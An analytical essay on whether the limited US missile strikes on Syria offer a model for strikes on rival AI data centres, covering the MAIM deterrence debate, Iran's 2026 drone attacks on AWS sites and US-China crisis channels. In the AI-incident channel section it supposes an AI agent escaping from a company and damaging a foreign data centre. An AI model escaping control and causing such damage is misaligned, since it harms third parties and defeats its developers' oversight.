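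The critics also overstate how much American assurances encouraged Assad. Some people blamed remarks like Haley's on 30 March 2017 for the attack on Khan Shaykhun five days later. But the OPCW found that Syrian aircraft had already dropped sarin on Ltamenah on 24 March, and again at about six in the morning on the 30th, before Haley spoke. The second flight took off from Shayrat. Her remark may have made Assad bolder, but it cannot explain why he had started using sarin again.

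The low odds of any punishment probably mattered more than the size of the strikes. The United States responded with missiles to two of 336 chemical attacks, or about 0.6 percent. The odds were much higher for attacks that killed more than forty people and that international investigators later confirmed. Three attacks fit that description, at Ghouta, Khan Shaykhun and Douma, and the United States responded with missiles to the last two. Bigger strikes would not have made small chlorine attacks any riskier for Syrian commanders, but more frequent strikes might have.

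### What a fair test of deterrence would need

To know whether the strikes deterred Assad, we would have to know how many chemical attacks he would have carried out without them. This is especially hard for sarin, because the worst sarin attacks were rare. From late 2012 to April 2017, about 52 months, international investigators confirmed two that killed more than fifty people. If such attacks came at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a later period would be

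e^(−expected number of attacks), where e is about 2.718.

At a rate of two attacks in 52 months, we should expect about 0.46 attacks in the year after the first strike. The chance of none is about 63 percent, so a year without attacks would have been likely even if the strike had no effect. Over the longer period to March 2020, when a ceasefire ended the last big offensive in Idlib, the expected number rises to about 1.35 and the chance of none falls to about 26 percent. The real rate was surely not steady, but the calculation shows that we can infer little from the absence of a rare event.

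Chlorine attacks were common enough that chance cannot explain why they almost stopped. But several things changed in 2018 besides the American strike. Gizmodo notes that the lull coincided with a large swing in Assad's favour, and his forces had just taken Eastern Ghouta, where many of the attacks had occurred. In June 2018 the OPCW's members gave it the power to name those responsible for attacks. Russia may also have told Assad to stop because it feared a third strike or was tired of defending him at the Security Council.

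A fair test would therefore compare similar battles, such as assaults on towns where rebels were holding out, and count how often government forces used gas before and after each strike. It would need separate counts for sarin and chlorine and the same standard of proof throughout. The Idlib offensives of 2019 and 2020 are the best test case because Assad's forces fought hard there for months and sometimes made no progress, as at Kabana. If they used chlorine only once in all that fighting, victory elsewhere in Syria does not explain their restraint well, and the case for deterrence is fairly good. But Turkish troops were also in Idlib, and a gas attack that killed some of them could have brought Turkey further into the war.

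Syrian records could show whether the strikes deterred chemical attacks much better than further counting of attacks could. The new government has given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. It has also arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, and inspectors have interviewed former chemical weapons experts. An order from the weeks after 14 April 2018 telling commanders to stop using chlorine because of American missiles would be strong evidence of deterrence. An order giving a different reason, or evidence that commanders had stopped asking for gas because they no longer needed it, would count against deterrence.

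The search may slow before anyone finds such an order. In October 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that the organization might have to cut back its work in Syria because member states had not paid their dues on time. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* names the United States as the main late payer.

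## Proposals to strike AI infrastructure and attacks on data centres so far

The strikes on Syria punished Assad's government for using weapons it already had. Some writers on AI policy think governments may one day attack a rival to stop it from finishing an AI system that would let the rival dominate them. The targets would be AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, power supply and stored models that developers use to train and run AI systems.

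In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in Time magazine for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI work. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, the countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls. In 2025 the debate moved on from enforcing a treaty to what rival powers might do to each other without one.

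### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the argument is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They named their thesis Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

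The first premise is that a state close to AI dominance threatens everyone else. A superintelligence would be vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, so the only state with one could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond. It might even be able to disable their nuclear forces. Its rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that an American promise to use a superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. The United States had a similar problem when it tried to convince Moscow that its aims in Syria were limited.

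The second premise is that rivals can detect such a project in time to sabotage it. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily hide them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most AI companies have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against these threats, but doing so would slow it down in the race.

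Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from these premises that the threat of sabotage will deter governments, because a government that expects rivals to wreck its project before it is finished has good reason to hold back or negotiate.

It is not obvious whether this is a forecast or a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs the two. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. But they want governments to maintain a system of deterrence, and a threat deters only if somebody has prepared to carry it out.

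### From spying to missiles

The paper sets out a ladder of increasingly serious measures.

| Step | What it could involve |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out what a rival is building and where |
| Covert sabotage | Insiders or hackers quietly spoiling training data, models or chips |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Destroying data centres or the power plants that supply them |
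| Broader hostilities | Threatening or attacking things unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep a conflict from reaching the top of the escalation ladder. Governments should explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a small attack for the start of a war. They should build the largest data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary services. They should also improve their cyberattacks, so that they are less likely to need missiles.

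Hendrycks and Khoja say that each of the lower steps also signals that the attacker is growing more alarmed and might go further. This works better for open attacks than for secret ones. Engineers whose training run fails may blame a software bug, and a government that does not know it has been attacked cannot take the attack as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can prove who did it. That may be true of the general risk, but a government has to know who attacked it, and why, before it can work out what to change.

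### Red lines that nobody can see

Deterrence needs a red line, an act that both sides know will bring a response. Hendrycks has proposed that the red line be what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. He expects a recursion to take months to produce a superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

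MIRI doubts that the line is clear enough. AI already speeds up researchers' work, and its contribution will probably grow smoothly, so a state could approach full automation without ever taking a step that obviously justified an attack. A company could get there without aiming to automate research, because a model trained to program better would probably be better at AI research too. Developers also keep improving models after training in ways they cannot fully predict, and a foreign intelligence service would have even less idea of what a model could do.

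David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, adds that a recursion might move too fast for rivals to notice it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days or weeks, and answer that in most projections it would take months to years. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have said that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no state has used a cyberattack to bring down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a rise in the share of research done by machines could pass unnoticed outside the company, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout, even if nobody knew beforehand how large it had to be to bring a nuclear response.

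AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the related objection that states will find it harder to watch each other's progress than MAIM assumes. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect.

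Hendrycks and Khoja think spying can fill the gap at first, with formal verification coming later. They add that a rival that refused inspections and fortified its data centres would have shown its hostile intentions. But the rival might instead be protecting trade secrets, or military work unrelated to superintelligence.

MIRI would draw the lines much earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to monitor. But a state that enforced such limits would block advanced AI altogether, including the useful kinds, and its rivals might find that harder to accept than a ban on one method of research.

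### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Even a well-timed attack might only cause a delay. Wildeford and Delaney say a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere, and could also spread the work over many sites or put some of the equipment underground. MIRI adds that engineers monitor training closely and could return to a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. It says Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In MIRI's experience of two tabletop exercises, which it acknowledges is a small sample, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it.

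In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the policy research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state which gives up its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage.

A little algebra shows how strong this objection is. Let V be what a state would gain by finishing, L the value of the programme it would otherwise lose, and p the chance that sabotage succeeds. A state that stops loses L for certain. One that continues gains V with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Continuing is better when

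(1 − p)V − pL > −L, which simplifies to (1 − p)(V + L) > 0.

This holds for any p below 1, so even sabotage that worked 99 percent of the time would not deter. The attacker would have to add a further penalty, D, large enough that

pD > (1 − p)(V + L).

With invented values of 100 for V and 10 for L, D would have to exceed about 12 if sabotage worked 90 percent of the time, and 110 if it worked half the time. MIRI similarly concludes that if sabotage can only delay a project, the threat has to rest on wider punishment, such as attacks on things unrelated to AI, and that such punishment is much more likely to lead to war.

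Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reply to part of this. If the threat covers only the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, a state can obey without giving up its whole programme. Suppose its loss from obeying is 1 instead of 10. Sabotage with a success rate above about 92 percent would then deter it without any extra penalty. That is still a high success rate to expect of attacks that nobody has tried on this scale. They also argue that the threat is useful even when it fails to deter, since a state that fortifies its data centres has less to spend on research.

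### The temptation to strike early

A government that waits for clear proof of a recursion may act too late. If it attacks sooner, it may destroy an ordinary commercial project and start a war over a mistake. Rehman and colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the race for superintelligence, not MAIM. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

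This is a fair defence if governments would consider such attacks anyway. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that they would. States now treat AI training as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as far outside acceptable behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as security officials understand the stakes. But if the norm against such strikes is still strong, describing them as reasonable self-defence could weaken it before anyone has agreed on inspections or red lines.

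Other states might also deter the attack itself. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on cyberattacks to make missiles unnecessary, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, but companies have good reason to protect their models from theft.

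Two contributors to RAND's commentary have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities, whoever builds it first. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

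This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. A country confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to bomb the rival's data centres. But Hendrycks and Khoja would probably see a resilient project as a fortified one. The disagreement depends largely on whether any defence could hold against a superintelligence. If none could, resilience would do little to reassure the state that was behind.

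### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

States had attacked data centres before 2026. Microsoft says, for example, that Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its 2022 invasion. But Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that, according to the Uptime Institute, the Iranian attacks of March 2026 were the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud-computing companies.

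On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. In its first statement, which 404 Media quoted, Amazon said only that "objects" had hit a data centre at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in the Emirates) and caused "sparks and fire". Late the next day, Amazon named drones as the cause and warned of a long recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

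The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. AWS divides its Emirati operation into three zones, each with its own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The drones knocked out two of the zones. About 60 AWS services went down in the region, and several large banks, a ride-hailing company and payment firms reported problems. Still, AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption as local and limited compared with the worldwide outages that software faults have caused at AWS.

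Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the US military there. Amazon would not comment. Tom's Hardware quotes Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, who said classified work stayed in US-only facilities but the attacks might have affected contractors' data. The Guard's explanation does not cover the two sites in the Emirates, which were hit directly.

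Neither AP nor Tom's Hardware reports that Iran warned anyone beforehand. Amazon advised customers to move their work out of the region only after the drones hit, which suggests it had no usable warning.

In July the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) and Al Bawaba's *Iran claims destroying Amazon facility in Bahrain* (2026). The claim came from Iran alone and may be exaggerated. In September a damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon was repairing them but had given no completion date, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reported that month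 that some customers had permanently lost data.

The attacks give some support to both sides of the MAIM debate. Cheap drones disabled large buildings for more than six months, so data centres are vulnerable. But customers could move much of their work elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney would expect. A company training a very large model might find it harder to move because it needs a huge number of chips working together. The Gulf attacks did not test that case.

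No publicly known physical attack on a data centre was meant to slow the development of AI. The US military used AWS to run a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so Iran may have hoped to disrupt AI that was already in use. Even then, its aim would have been to hinder an enemy's war effort, not to stop anyone from building a more powerful system. Iran's drone strikes may still have slowed AI construction in the Gulf. OpenAI had planned to take about one gigawatt of a five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, but people familiar with the matter told reporters that it had not signed a lease by September. They did not say whether the strikes were the reason.

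## Which features would carry over to a strike on AI data centres

Suppose a government learns that a nuclear-armed rival is training an AI system it considers dangerous, and decides to destroy the chips with cruise missiles. The rival might be renting the chips in a third country or running them in a data centre on its own soil. The attacker wants to stop this one project without starting a war. It could try what the United States did in Syria by giving advance warning, choosing narrow targets, stating a limited purpose and announcing when the attack was over. But each of these steps depended on conditions in Syria that may be missing in these cases.

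### Who has to be reassured

| | Syria | Rented chips in a third country | Data centre on the rival's soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose territory the missiles hit | Syria's | The host's | The rival's |
| Who loses something valuable | Assad's government | The rival, the host and other customers | The rival |
| Whom the attacker must reassure | Russia, the patron | The rival and the host | The rival |

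In the 2017 and 2018 strikes, the United States could frighten the Syrian government while reassuring Russia. But if the missiles hit a rival's own data centre, the state that needs reassuring is also the one attacked. It has to accept the loss and trust its attacker's word that nothing worse is coming.

Russia probably held back in 2017 and 2018 partly because the Syrian targets were not worth a fight. That reason would not carry over to a strike on AI data centres. An attacker would risk such a strike only against a project it thought could change the balance of power, so it could hardly tell the rival that the loss was minor.

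A strike on a rival's data centre in a third country is closer to the Syrian case, because the missiles would not hit the rival's territory and it may have no soldiers nearby. But the rival would lose its own work, whereas Russia was protecting a client's laboratories. The host country would also be bombed for what the rival did, and it might have a powerful protector of its own.

Missiles would also be a strange choice against most hosts, because a government that can persuade the host to cut the power does not need them. The United States already uses trade rules for a similar purpose. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. HeadTopics' *Trump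 and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says shipments to countries including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. A strike makes most sense against a host much like Assad's Syria, one that has refused to cooperate, perhaps because it depends on the rival.

### A phone line that somebody answers

The line between Qatar and Khmeimim worked because both air forces flew over Syria every day and needed to avoid each other. The United States and China, the rivals that writers on AI usually have in mind, have nothing comparable.

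The closest equivalent between the US and China is the maritime safety talks held under a 1998 agreement. Beijing suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. At the latest session, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, officers reviewed how the two sides had applied their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The talks may help prevent a collision in the South China Sea, but two meetings a year cannot build the familiarity that officers in Syria gained from ten or more calls a day.

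Beijing also suspended a military hotline in August 2022. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but they have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Russia kept answering the phone in Syria even when it said it had suspended the agreement, because its own pilots would have been in danger if it had stopped. China had no aircrew at risk over South Carolina, so it could refuse the call without endangering any.

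Both governments say they want to improve on this. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that this was the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) says they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate.

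Progress on the memorandum was still slow that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Kommersant's *SCMP*, which summarises South China Morning Post reporting, says the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the document should cover. It also cites experts who think the existing channels suit accidental collisions but not a large strategic crisis.

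It is not obvious who should call whom to warn of a strike. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* points out that the United States has long avoided suggesting that China's defence minister is the proper counterpart of the US defence secretary. A government would need to settle this before launching a strike.

#### The AI-incident channel

The September summit also produced a plan for a separate channel for AI incidents, which the White House called a "bilateral communication channel" (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries were establishing the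 channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes analysts' views on what the channel might be for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources without permission. He said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She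 said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

None of these analysts suggested using the channel to announce a missile strike, and technical staff at an AI safety institute would be the wrong people to take that call unless they could put it through to a military command centre at once. But the channel could help to prevent a strike. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and damaged a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing might take it for sabotage and retaliate. They would have a reason to wait if the American side called promptly to say that nobody had ordered the attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also deny it, so the caller would need to back up the denial, perhaps by handing over the agent's logs and helping to stop the agent.

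If the data centre is in a third country, the most urgent calls would go to the host, which controls the airspace and can get the workers out. The attacker might already have a good line to the host's air force. If the strike is on the rival's own soil, the attacker has only minutes to reach the people who decide about nuclear weapons, which the colonels in Qatar never had to do.

### What notice gives away

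Jets could leave Shayrat before the missiles arrived, but much of the equipment at Barzah was fixed in place. An AI data centre contains chips that are as hard to move as a laboratory and models that can be transferred elsewhere faster than jets can be flown out.

A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns in training, takes up about two terabytes if each number needs two bytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying it would take

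(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10¹⁰ bits per second) = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes.

Engineers could send the files three times in the ninety minutes of warning that Russia had before the Shayrat strike. To resume an unfinished training run, they would also want the running values that the training software uses to adjust the model. These could bring the total to about 14 terabytes, which would take a little over three hours to send on the same connection, or 19 minutes on one ten times as fast. Real transfers are slower than these ideal times, but large developers often have much faster connections.

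| Target | Time needed to save it | Could the enemy save it with 90 minutes' notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ready to fly | Minutes | Yes |
| Finished model, 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | Yes |
| Unfinished training run, 14 terabytes | 3 hours, or 19 minutes on a faster link | Only on the faster link |
| Laboratory equipment | Days or weeks | Mostly no |
| Racks of AI chips | Days or weeks | No, apart from a few chips |

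A strike meant to destroy a finished model would probably fail with or without a warning, because a careful developer already keeps copies of the files elsewhere. Ninety minutes' notice would do little to weaken a strike meant to destroy chips, since a loaded rack can weigh more than a tonne and engineers have to disconnect its power and cooling before they can move it. A week of threats like Trump's in April 2018 would weaken it more, because a crew could remove the most valuable parts and truck them away.

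Warning a rival before bombing a data centre would be a weaker signal of limited aims than the warning before the 2017 Shayrat strike. That warning would have hurt a longer campaign against Syrian aircraft, which could be flown elsewhere. An attacker planning to bomb ten data centres would lose much less by announcing the first strike, because the chips in the other nine cannot be moved far. The rival would therefore learn little from the warning about whether more data centres were next.

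If a state warns its rival before striking its data centres, the strike is very unlikely to be the start of an attack on the rival's nuclear missiles. A state trying to destroy those missiles on the ground would depend on surprise, because an hour's warning would let the rival send its mobile launchers into the countryside. When missiles are flying towards the rival's own territory, mistaking the strike for such an attack is the most dangerous misunderstanding to prevent, so warning would matter more than it did in Syria.

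Advance warning would also be riskier to give. Russia could not have stopped the missiles in 2017, but a large power defending its own country has many more radars, interceptors and fighters. Given ninety minutes, it might shoot down much of the salvo or hit the ships before they fired. An attacker might give fifteen minutes instead, which is enough to empty a building but perhaps not enough for a duty officer to get the warning to the head of state and for anyone to check it.

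If the rival's data centre were in a third country, the attacker would mainly warn the host country, which would probably tell the rival, as Russia probably told Syria. The rival would then copy its files and keep its engineers away. An attacker that wanted only to destroy the chips could accept that.

### Iran's warnings to the United States

Most of the evidence from Syria concerns warning the target's patron, Russia. Iran has twice given advance word of missile attacks on American bases, and in those cases it was trying to calm the same country it was about to strike.

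In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general, in Baghdad. Five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at al-Asad air base and a site near Erbil, both in Iraq. The Iraqi prime minister's office said that Iran had sent a message shortly after midnight that its response had begun or was about to begin and would hit only places where American troops were. The message did not name the places. The missiles landed at about 1:30 a.m.

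No Americans died, though doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in about 110 service members. Iran's foreign minister said the response was finished and Iran did not want a war, and Trump said Iran appeared to be standing down.

The Iranian message may not have saved many lives, because American commanders, acting on their own intelligence, had already moved people and aircraft. McKenzie, who by then led Central Command, later estimated that the missiles could have killed 100 to 150 Americans if no one had been moved, and said he had a plan to retaliate if Americans died. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Iran had meant to kill people. If he was right, the attack looked limited afterwards mainly because the commanders had moved people in time.

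The second attack came on 23 June 2025, the day after the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, the base in Qatar where American officers had once staffed the phone line to the Russians. Iran had warned of the attack, Qatar had closed its airspace, and the Americans had already moved most of their aircraft. The missiles hurt nobody. Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning, and within hours he announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

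These cases show that a nuclear power can accept an attack on its own forces when it has been warned. They also show that a warning passed through an intermediary can be enough, which is encouraging for states without a working hotline. But for three reasons, they give little reassurance to a state planning to strike a data centre.

Both times Iran fired missiles at American bases, it was replying to an American attack, so Washington could treat the missiles as the end of an exchange, whereas a strike on a data centre would start one. The bases were also in Iraq and Qatar, which makes the Iranian strikes closer to an attack in a third country than to one on the victim's own soil.

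The most important reason is that the Americans lost very little at Al Udeid, where one missile damaged a dome that housed communications equipment. Iran could let its target escape because it mainly wanted to show its own people that it had hit back. An attacker that wants to stop an AI project has to destroy the chips, so a warning that let the rival save them would defeat the purpose. The rival's engineers would survive, which would remove one strong motive for revenge, but the rival would still have lost its project.

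A few hours after the missiles landed in the 2020 attack, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said the crew had mistaken it for an American cruise missile. Iran's leaders had already signalled that their attack was over, but the crew was still expecting an American reply. After a strike on their country, crews guarding nuclear forces would similarly expect another attack, even if both governments wanted to stop.

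### Targets that match a purpose

The targets in Syria supported the stated purpose because outsiders could see their connection to chemical weapons, and because nearly every state, including Syria and Russia, had joined a treaty banning them. Russia denied that Syria had used gas but did not claim that Syria had a right to use it.

No treaty forbids training a powerful AI model. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must be involved in major military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement. The agreement concerns how armies use AI, so a company could train a superintelligence without breaking it. The same article reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes an early treaty unlikely.

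Without a shared rule, the rival would judge the attacker's purpose by everything else the attacker had done. In early December 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not seeking "the strangulation of China" or regime change, The Korea Times reported. But two weeks earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If an American missile then hit a Chinese data centre for safety reasons, Chinese officials would probably see it as the next step in an effort to keep China behind, and they might do so even if the American president sincerely feared the system being trained there.

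The attacker's aims would also be harder to infer from the target, because one cloud company may serve ordinary businesses, banks and armed forces, as Amazon does. A strike on a shared data centre could look like an attack on the economy or the armed forces, and it would harm customers with no connection to the AI project. Shared buildings are especially likely when the rival is renting in a third country, and the owner might even be a company from the attacker's own country.

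A site that a developer uses only for training would be a much better match. The rival would also know exactly what was in a building on its own soil, whereas Russia had to rely on what Syria said about Barzah. If the missiles hit only the secret project, the rival's leaders would recognise that the attacker had chosen its target narrowly, even if they denied it in public. But if the attacker's spies were wrong and the building was being used to train a weather model, they would conclude that the stated purpose was a pretext.

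The attacker would also need to leave air defences and command posts alone, and distance may make that difficult. A Tomahawk can fly about 1,600 kilometres, which was enough for Syria, but a data centre deep inside a large country may be out of reach from the sea. The attacker would then need to send bombers into the rival's airspace, probably after attacking its radars, or use longer-range missiles. Either option would look more like the start of a major war, and some of these bombers and missiles can carry nuclear weapons.

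### Declaring the attack over

Mattis could call the 2018 strike a "one-time shot" because its stated task was small enough to finish in one night. Assad could also stay in power while meeting the condition for avoiding another strike.

Destroying a data centre does not finish an AI project in the same way, because the developer can rebuild or move the work. If the attacker wants a lasting delay, it may have to strike again each time the project recovers. Suppose, with invented figures, that each strike delays the project by six months and the attacker wants two years. It would need four strikes. If each carried an independent 10 percent chance of war, the chance of getting through all four without one would be

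0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66 percent.

The figure is probably too hopeful, because the risk would grow with each strike. After the first strike, the rival could partly believe that the attack was over, but after the second it would know that the attacker would strike again once new chips were running, even if it had announced an end. Russia's most convincing evidence in 2018 that the attack would be limited was that the United States had stopped after Shayrat, whereas repeated strikes on data centres would give the rival evidence that the attacker does not stop.

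The American strikes on Iran are the closest real example to a strike on AI data centres. In June 2025 the United States bombed fixed sites to set back a technical programme, and its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the mission had not been about regime change. Eight months later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The second attack had more than one cause, but it gives other governments reason to doubt an American promise to strike a technical programme only once.

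An attacker could instead promise not to strike again unless the rival rebuilt. This promise would be honest, and it has the same form as the American promise to Assad. But the rival would have to give up large-scale computing for as long as the attacker wished, without a treaty that also bound the attacker. Assad could win his war without chlorine, whereas a great power that expects AI to decide its future prosperity and security would find this condition very hard to accept. The attacker would also find it hard to verify compliance, since the rival could rebuild in secret or spread the work over many ordinary sites.

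In the third-country case, the rival could move its project to another host, and the attacker would have to decide whether to strike there too. A campaign across several neutral countries would turn far more governments against the attacker than the Syrian strikes did. Such a campaign might still be less likely to start a nuclear war than a second strike on the rival's own soil.

### The best case for copying Syria

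A defender of such strikes could accept most of these difficulties and argue that they can be managed. Suppose the rival trains its most dangerous system at one isolated site with a small staff. The attacker gives notice, so the staff survive and nobody mistakes the strike for a nuclear first strike. The missiles land within two minutes and hit nothing else. The attacker also controls the supply of advanced chips, so the rival needs two years to replace what it lost. One strike then achieves what would otherwise take four, and on the earlier figures the chance of avoiding war rises from 66 to 90 percent.

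The defender could add that nuclear-armed states have good reasons not to let a limited attack grow. In May 2025 India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India described the strikes as measured and non-escalatory, and said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and within four days each side was attacking the other's air bases, after which they agreed to a ceasefire. Pakistan retaliated despite India's stated limits, but the fighting stopped well short of nuclear war.

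This argument is reasonable, and it is strongest for the third-country case. An attacker with good intelligence, a dedicated target and control over replacement chips could reproduce much of what the United States did in Syria. The rival would be angry, but it could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or a strike on the attacker's own rented computing, none of which would require striking the attacker's homeland.

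The argument is much weaker for a strike on the rival's own soil, because it needs many favourable conditions at once. The developer has to leave its project in one exposed place, although any talk of such strikes gives it a reason to spread out. The rival has to be unable to get chips elsewhere, including from its own factories, for years. An attacker with that much control over chips might do better to restrict the supply further instead of striking. Even a 10 percent risk of war between nuclear powers would be worth taking only if the attacker was very confident that the project was about to cause something comparably bad.

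The Indian and Iranian cases also suggest that the victim would retaliate. Iran said it had fired as many missiles at Al Udeid as the United States had dropped bombs on its nuclear sites. A rival that followed this example would target one of the attacker's large data centres, perhaps give a similar warning, and describe its reply as limited too. The attacker would then have to decide whether to accept the loss of its own project, as it had asked its rival to do.
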